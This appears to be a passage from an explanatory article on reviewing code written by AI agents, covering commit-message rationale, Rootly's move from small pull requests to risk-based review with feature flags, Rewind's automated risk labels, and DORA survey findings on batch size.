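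Another claimed advantage is that each commit message stays attached to the exact change it describes. But if a team squashes the timeout fix and the parser refactoring into one commit, a reader can no longer tell from the message which edits a constraint applies to.

Nobody appears to have tested whether Lore helps. Stetsenko proposes a trial in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary messages. The trial would measure how often agents succeed and how often they suggest solutions the team has already rejected. But with only two teams, Lore's effect would be hard to separate from differences between the people on them.

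### Who should write the reason

One view is that the person who gave the agent its task should write the reason for the change, because it often comes from outside the repository, such as from a customer complaint or a contract requirement. Stetsenko quotes a practitioner saying that AI cannot capture "business context, user feedback, or strategic decisions".

People often leave the reason for a change out of the commit message, but a tool can prompt them to include it. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) reports that when students used a commit tool designed to encourage messages covering both what changed and why, 76% of their messages included both. The students tended to omit the reason when other tools did not require one.

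The opposing view is that much of the explanation already exists in the agent's plan and session log, so nobody should have to write it again. Estes and colleagues propose extracting it for reviewers. The log contains the user's request, and reverted edits may show which alternatives the agent tried. A test that failed before the first edit suggests the change was necessary. The log could also help group edits into commits, since the agent often reproduces a problem, edits and tests separately for each goal.

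Estes and colleagues judge that a reader can answer only one of 11 questions directly from a log: who or what wrote the code, and from what prompt. The reader can partly answer nine others, including why the change was made, but cannot tell who has the expertise to review it. Their method would link each item in a summary to a step in the log and label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation. The automatic check would confirm that the agent wrote the quoted words, but not that they were true. Estes and colleagues have not yet tested whether such summaries help reviewers.

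The log is probably a better source than the user for failed attempts and test results, which the user may never have seen. The user is the better source for the health checks and the background jobs, unless the request already mentioned them. If the user typed only "fix the timeout", the agent should ask why or leave the reason out. A later reader may look for the real reason if the message gives none, but probably won't if it gives a convincing false one.

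## The case for reviewing whole features instead of small changes

Some teams whose agents write most of their code have stopped asking for small changes. One is Rootly, which sells incident management software. Its *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* describes two years of stacked pull requests, each no longer than a couple of hundred lines, and explains why the company dropped the rule in 2026.

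Someone who writes code by hand might build a data model first, then the service that uses it, then the screen users see. Each step is a natural place for a review. An agent returns all of these at once, along with tests and a database migration (a scripted change to how the database stores its data). Splitting the result is then extra work, and Rootly found that reviewers still had to understand the whole feature to judge any part of it, but across five browser tabs instead of one.

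Rootly asked its agents for stacks of pull requests, but found them "technically correct but contextually worse". Comments on the second pull request often depended on decisions in the fourth. Each pull request also referred to code that didn't yet exist in its base branch. This is normal for a stack if the base branch was main, but if it was the layer below, the agents had put the layers in the wrong order. Rootly gives no examples, so the trouble may have come from these particular stacks rather than from stacking.

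The strongest part of the argument concerns faults that reviewers can't see in a diff of any size. Rootly calls these context bugs, where the code works but acts on the wrong thing. For example, a migration might delete a database column that a background job still uses. The job isn't in the diff, so making the diff smaller wouldn't reveal the problem. In *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026), Rootly's chief technology officer describes an agent that was moving the company between two systems for switching features on and off. The code was correct and the tests passed, but the agent changed the wrong switch in the wrong system, which broke a feature in the test environment for hours.

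### Harm instead of line count

Rootly now sorts changes by blast radius, meaning how much harm a fault could do. It treats a 12-line change to the index of a 50-million-row table as high risk, while a new 3,000-line feature can be low risk if it is switched off for customers.

The expected harm from a change is

probability that a fault gets through × harm if it does.

Suppose the 3,000-line feature has a 20% chance of a serious fault, but only 1% of users would encounter it before the team switched the feature off. On average, the feature would harm 0.2% of users. If the 12-line change has a 2% chance of a fault that would affect everyone, it would harm an average of 2% of users, ten times as many.

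Size still matters for the first part of the formula. Reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment missed more defects in large changes, so if two changes could do equal harm, the larger one probably needs more care. But line count may not be the best measure of size. Qodo, which sells a review tool, found that the number of hunks helped it decide how to review a change, since 40 scattered edits are usually harder to check than one long block.

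### What Rootly does now

1. **Explain the change.** The person who prompted the agent writes why the change is needed and what it affects. Rootly tells its agents not to write these sections, because they don't know the business reason.
2. **Plan how to undo it.** The author describes how to reverse the change safely, including any repairs to data, and adds a label of low, medium or high risk.
3. **Run an automated review.** An AI reviewer works out what users would notice if the change had a bug. It assesses the risk, scores the code against company standards, and states how confident it is.
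4. **Review according to risk.** A low-risk change gets a quick check from a person. For a high-risk one, the reviewer reads the dangerous parts closely, and the team may release it outside busy hours.
5. **Merge it switched off.** Significant features go behind a feature flag, a setting that turns code on or off without a new release.
6. **Turn it on gradually.** Rootly's own team gets the feature first, then a few customers, then 10% of them, then everyone. If something breaks, the team turns off the flag.

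Rootly doesn't publish figures on incidents, review time or faults before and after the switch. Rousseau also describes a wider plan to detect faults after release and undo them automatically, but writes, "I won't claim it works yet."

### Rewind's risk labels

Rewind, a data backup company, built a similar system after reading Rootly's account. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how more than a dozen AI reviewers each check one aspect of a pull request, such as its security or whether the change can be undone. An ordinary program then uses their findings to rate the risk as low, medium or high and decides whether the AI's approval is enough. Changes to authentication, encryption or the approval rules always need a human reviewer.

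The size of a change doesn't affect Rewind's risk label. North points out that a 12-line migration like the one in Rootly's example can lock the table and take down the whole product. But Rewind sends any change over about 10,000 lines to a person, because no reviewer, human or machine, can keep track of that much at once. Advocates of small changes make the same argument about much lower line counts.

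In the first two weeks, the system classified about 40% of pull requests as safe to approve without a human. When people also reviewed the changes it approved, they agreed about 99% of the time, and Rewind traced no reverts or incidents to these approvals. But many of the changes were one-line updates to the version of an internal library. The system also posted its decision on the pull request, which may have influenced the human reviewers.

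Two weeks is also too short to measure rare faults. Rewind merges about 40 pull requests a day, so the system approved at most about 220 in that time. If 1% of them had needed a revert, the chance of seeing no reverts would still be roughly one in ten.

A randomized trial at Meta provides better evidence that risk scores are useful. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied more than 15,000 changes that a language model had scored as the riskiest 5%. Some of the changes got an extra expert reviewer and a warning that authors could override. This raised the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. However, the model's score is only a prediction of faults, and the trial added review to risky changes, whereas Rootly and Rewind mainly want to reduce review for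 safe ones.

### Debois's objection to pull requests

Tessl's *Why Agents Are Forcing Enterprises to Finally Fix Their Dev Process* (2026) summarizes a panel at which Patrick Debois, an early leader of the DevOps movement, went further and called pull requests "a damn silly idea" inside most companies. He argued that open-source contributors may have different goals and have to earn trust. Colleagues already share goals and context, so waiting for approval is harder to justify when agents work quickly. Debois works for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents.

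This is an argument against waiting for approval rather than against small changes, since a team that trusts its members could drop pull requests and still commit each small step directly to main. The panel also discussed a method called Plan, Merge, Polish, in which a team merges a feature quickly behind a flag and improves it afterwards. The team merges quickly because a pull request that stays open for long starts to conflict with everyone else's work.

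### Faults that a flag does not contain

A feature flag controls only the code that checks it. If a migration deletes a column, the data is gone for every user, and turning off the flag doesn't bring it back. Rootly acknowledges this and requires a plan for undoing changes to stored data.

A flag can also leave security holes exposed. If it hides a button but the server still accepts the button's request, an attacker can send that request directly. Rootly itself warns about flags that cover the normal path through the code but not the error path. A hole that affects only 10% of customers can still leak data, and a rollback can't undo the leak.

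Slow decay of the design is harder to notice because nothing breaks. A technical lead writing for freeCodeCamp describes small, recurring problems in agents' code that looked plausible at a glance and would not have crashed the live system. An automated reviewer that checks for effects users would notice could easily miss them, though Rootly's check against company standards might catch some.

Feature flags are less useful when a change mixes purposes. Suppose an agent adds a 3,000-line feature behind a flag and also refactors code that the rest of the product uses. The refactoring takes effect as soon as the team deploys it, even if the flag is off. If the refactoring causes a fault, the team can easily undo it and keep the feature only when the refactoring has its own commit and the feature doesn't depend on it.

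Risk labels are a reason to split some changes, because a pull request is as risky as its riskiest part. A single migration can make an otherwise safe feature high risk, and Rootly's own description of a complete feature includes one. If the author submitted the migration separately, reviewers could concentrate on those few lines and check the rest quickly. Such a split is based on risk rather than line count, and seems compatible with most of Rootly's argument.

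A large feature can also be a single atomic commit, and the team may want to revert it as a unit. A single commit is a disadvantage when the team needs to keep most of the feature, or when bisect traces a bug to a commit of 3,000 lines.

### What DORA found about small batches

For *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. DORA asked how many lines their latest change had, how many changes usually went into a release, and how long a developer took to finish one task. It combined the answers into a batch-size score, then tested whether AI use was linked to different results in teams with large and small batches.

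| Outcome | Link with AI use, very large batches | Link with AI use, very small batches |
|---|---|---|
| Product performance | no clear link | medium increase |
| Friction at work | no clear link | medium decrease |
| Individual effectiveness | large increase | no clear link |

The first two rows favor small batches. The third fits Rootly's complaint that splitting an agent's work takes away some of the time the agent saves. DORA calls this reduction slight, although its chart suggests a larger one. It argues that the product matters more than how effective individuals feel, and concludes that small batches are better overall.

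Two other results give each side some support. AI use was more strongly linked to individual effectiveness among people who committed often, and to team performance among those who often used rollbacks. The second result fits Rootly's emphasis on undoing changes quickly.

DORA's survey found that teams using more AI had less stable releases, with more failures and urgent repairs. DORA suspects that large batches are partly responsible because they are harder to review. But it doesn't list greater stability among the benefits of small batches, so the survey doesn't show that small batches prevent these problems.

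The results are also self-reported at one point in time, and DORA describes them as comparisons rather than effects. Teams with small batches may be better organized in other ways. The score combines pull request size, task length and the number of changes in a release, so it doesn't isolate pull request size. A team like Rootly could have huge pull requests but release each one separately.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) reuses the 2025 survey and adds no new test of batch size. It recommends small batches to catch errors before they reach users. Its calculator example uses assumed figures, not measurements of AI's effects. In the example, a company goes from 50 releases a year with a 5% failure rate to 56 with a 6% rate. At four hours per failure and $100,000 an hour, the additional failures would cost about $344,000 a year.

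Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* disputes DORA's broader claim that good engineering practices protect teams from AI's disadvantages. Faros, which also sells products in this area, analyzed activity records from more than 4,000 teams. It found no evidence that teams with strong results before AI avoided the decline in quality that came with heavy AI use. This finding doesn't settle the question of batch size either, because a strong team can work in large or small batches.

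### Whether review is for finding faults

Rootly's and Rewind's automated reviewers look mainly for changes that could break something for users. But people also learn how the code works by reviewing it. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the right amount of review depends on how long the code will last, how many people have to understand it, and how much harm a fault could do. A team maintaining a ten-year-old system therefore has more reason to review its code than a developer working alone on a prototype, who has no team to inform.

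Under Rootly's policy, a reviewer can approve a large low-risk feature after checking the flag and the migration. This may be a sensible way to avoid harm, but it leaves the reviewer knowing little about the code. If the feature fails a year later, turning off the flag restores the rest of the product, but somebody still has to understand the feature to repair it. Augment Code's *State of AI-Native Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that 54% of 219 engineering leaders worried about losing shared understanding of their code. Augment sells coding agents, and the survey measured worry rather than actual loss.

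Bakker (2026) agrees in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* that colleagues shouldn't spend their time looking for bugs, which authors can find with their own agents. He wants authors to ask for opinions on specific decisions instead, such as the name of a new public interface. If there is nothing to discuss and the automated checks are good enough, a team with enough trust can merge without a review. This keeps people informed about important decisions, provided the author recognizes them.

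Neither Rootly nor Rewind reports testing how well its developers understand the code. They could test this by asking developers, a few weeks after a review, to explain a feature or change it without help.

### Whether splitting costs more context than it saves

Rootly says that splitting makes features harder to understand, based on its own reviewers' experience. But Salesforce found that switching between several large AI-assisted changes left senior reviewers less able to analyze code effectively. GitHub, which sells both coding agents and a stacking feature, says that agents more often abandon or misunderstand large pull requests that have no structured plan. The experiments on split reviews don't resolve this disagreement, because they used small changes written by people and gave mixed results.

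The answer may depend on how the author divides the feature. Rootly's examples suggest that it split features by technical layer, with the data model in one pull request and the screen in another. Herrington describes a team that instead limits each pull request to a single concern, implemented all the way through the code, and keeps it short enough to read in one sitting.

In the shopping example, the first pull request could let a customer search for a product by name and see its card. The next could add a price filter, with its own small changes to the catalog, the search service and the chat. Each pull request would show its reviewer a complete piece of behavior, so the reviewer would have less reason to open the others. But the second would still depend on the first, and both would change some of the same files.

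Sweers's alternative to tall stacks, small commits in one pull request, would also avoid the five tabs. Rootly doesn't say whether it tried this.
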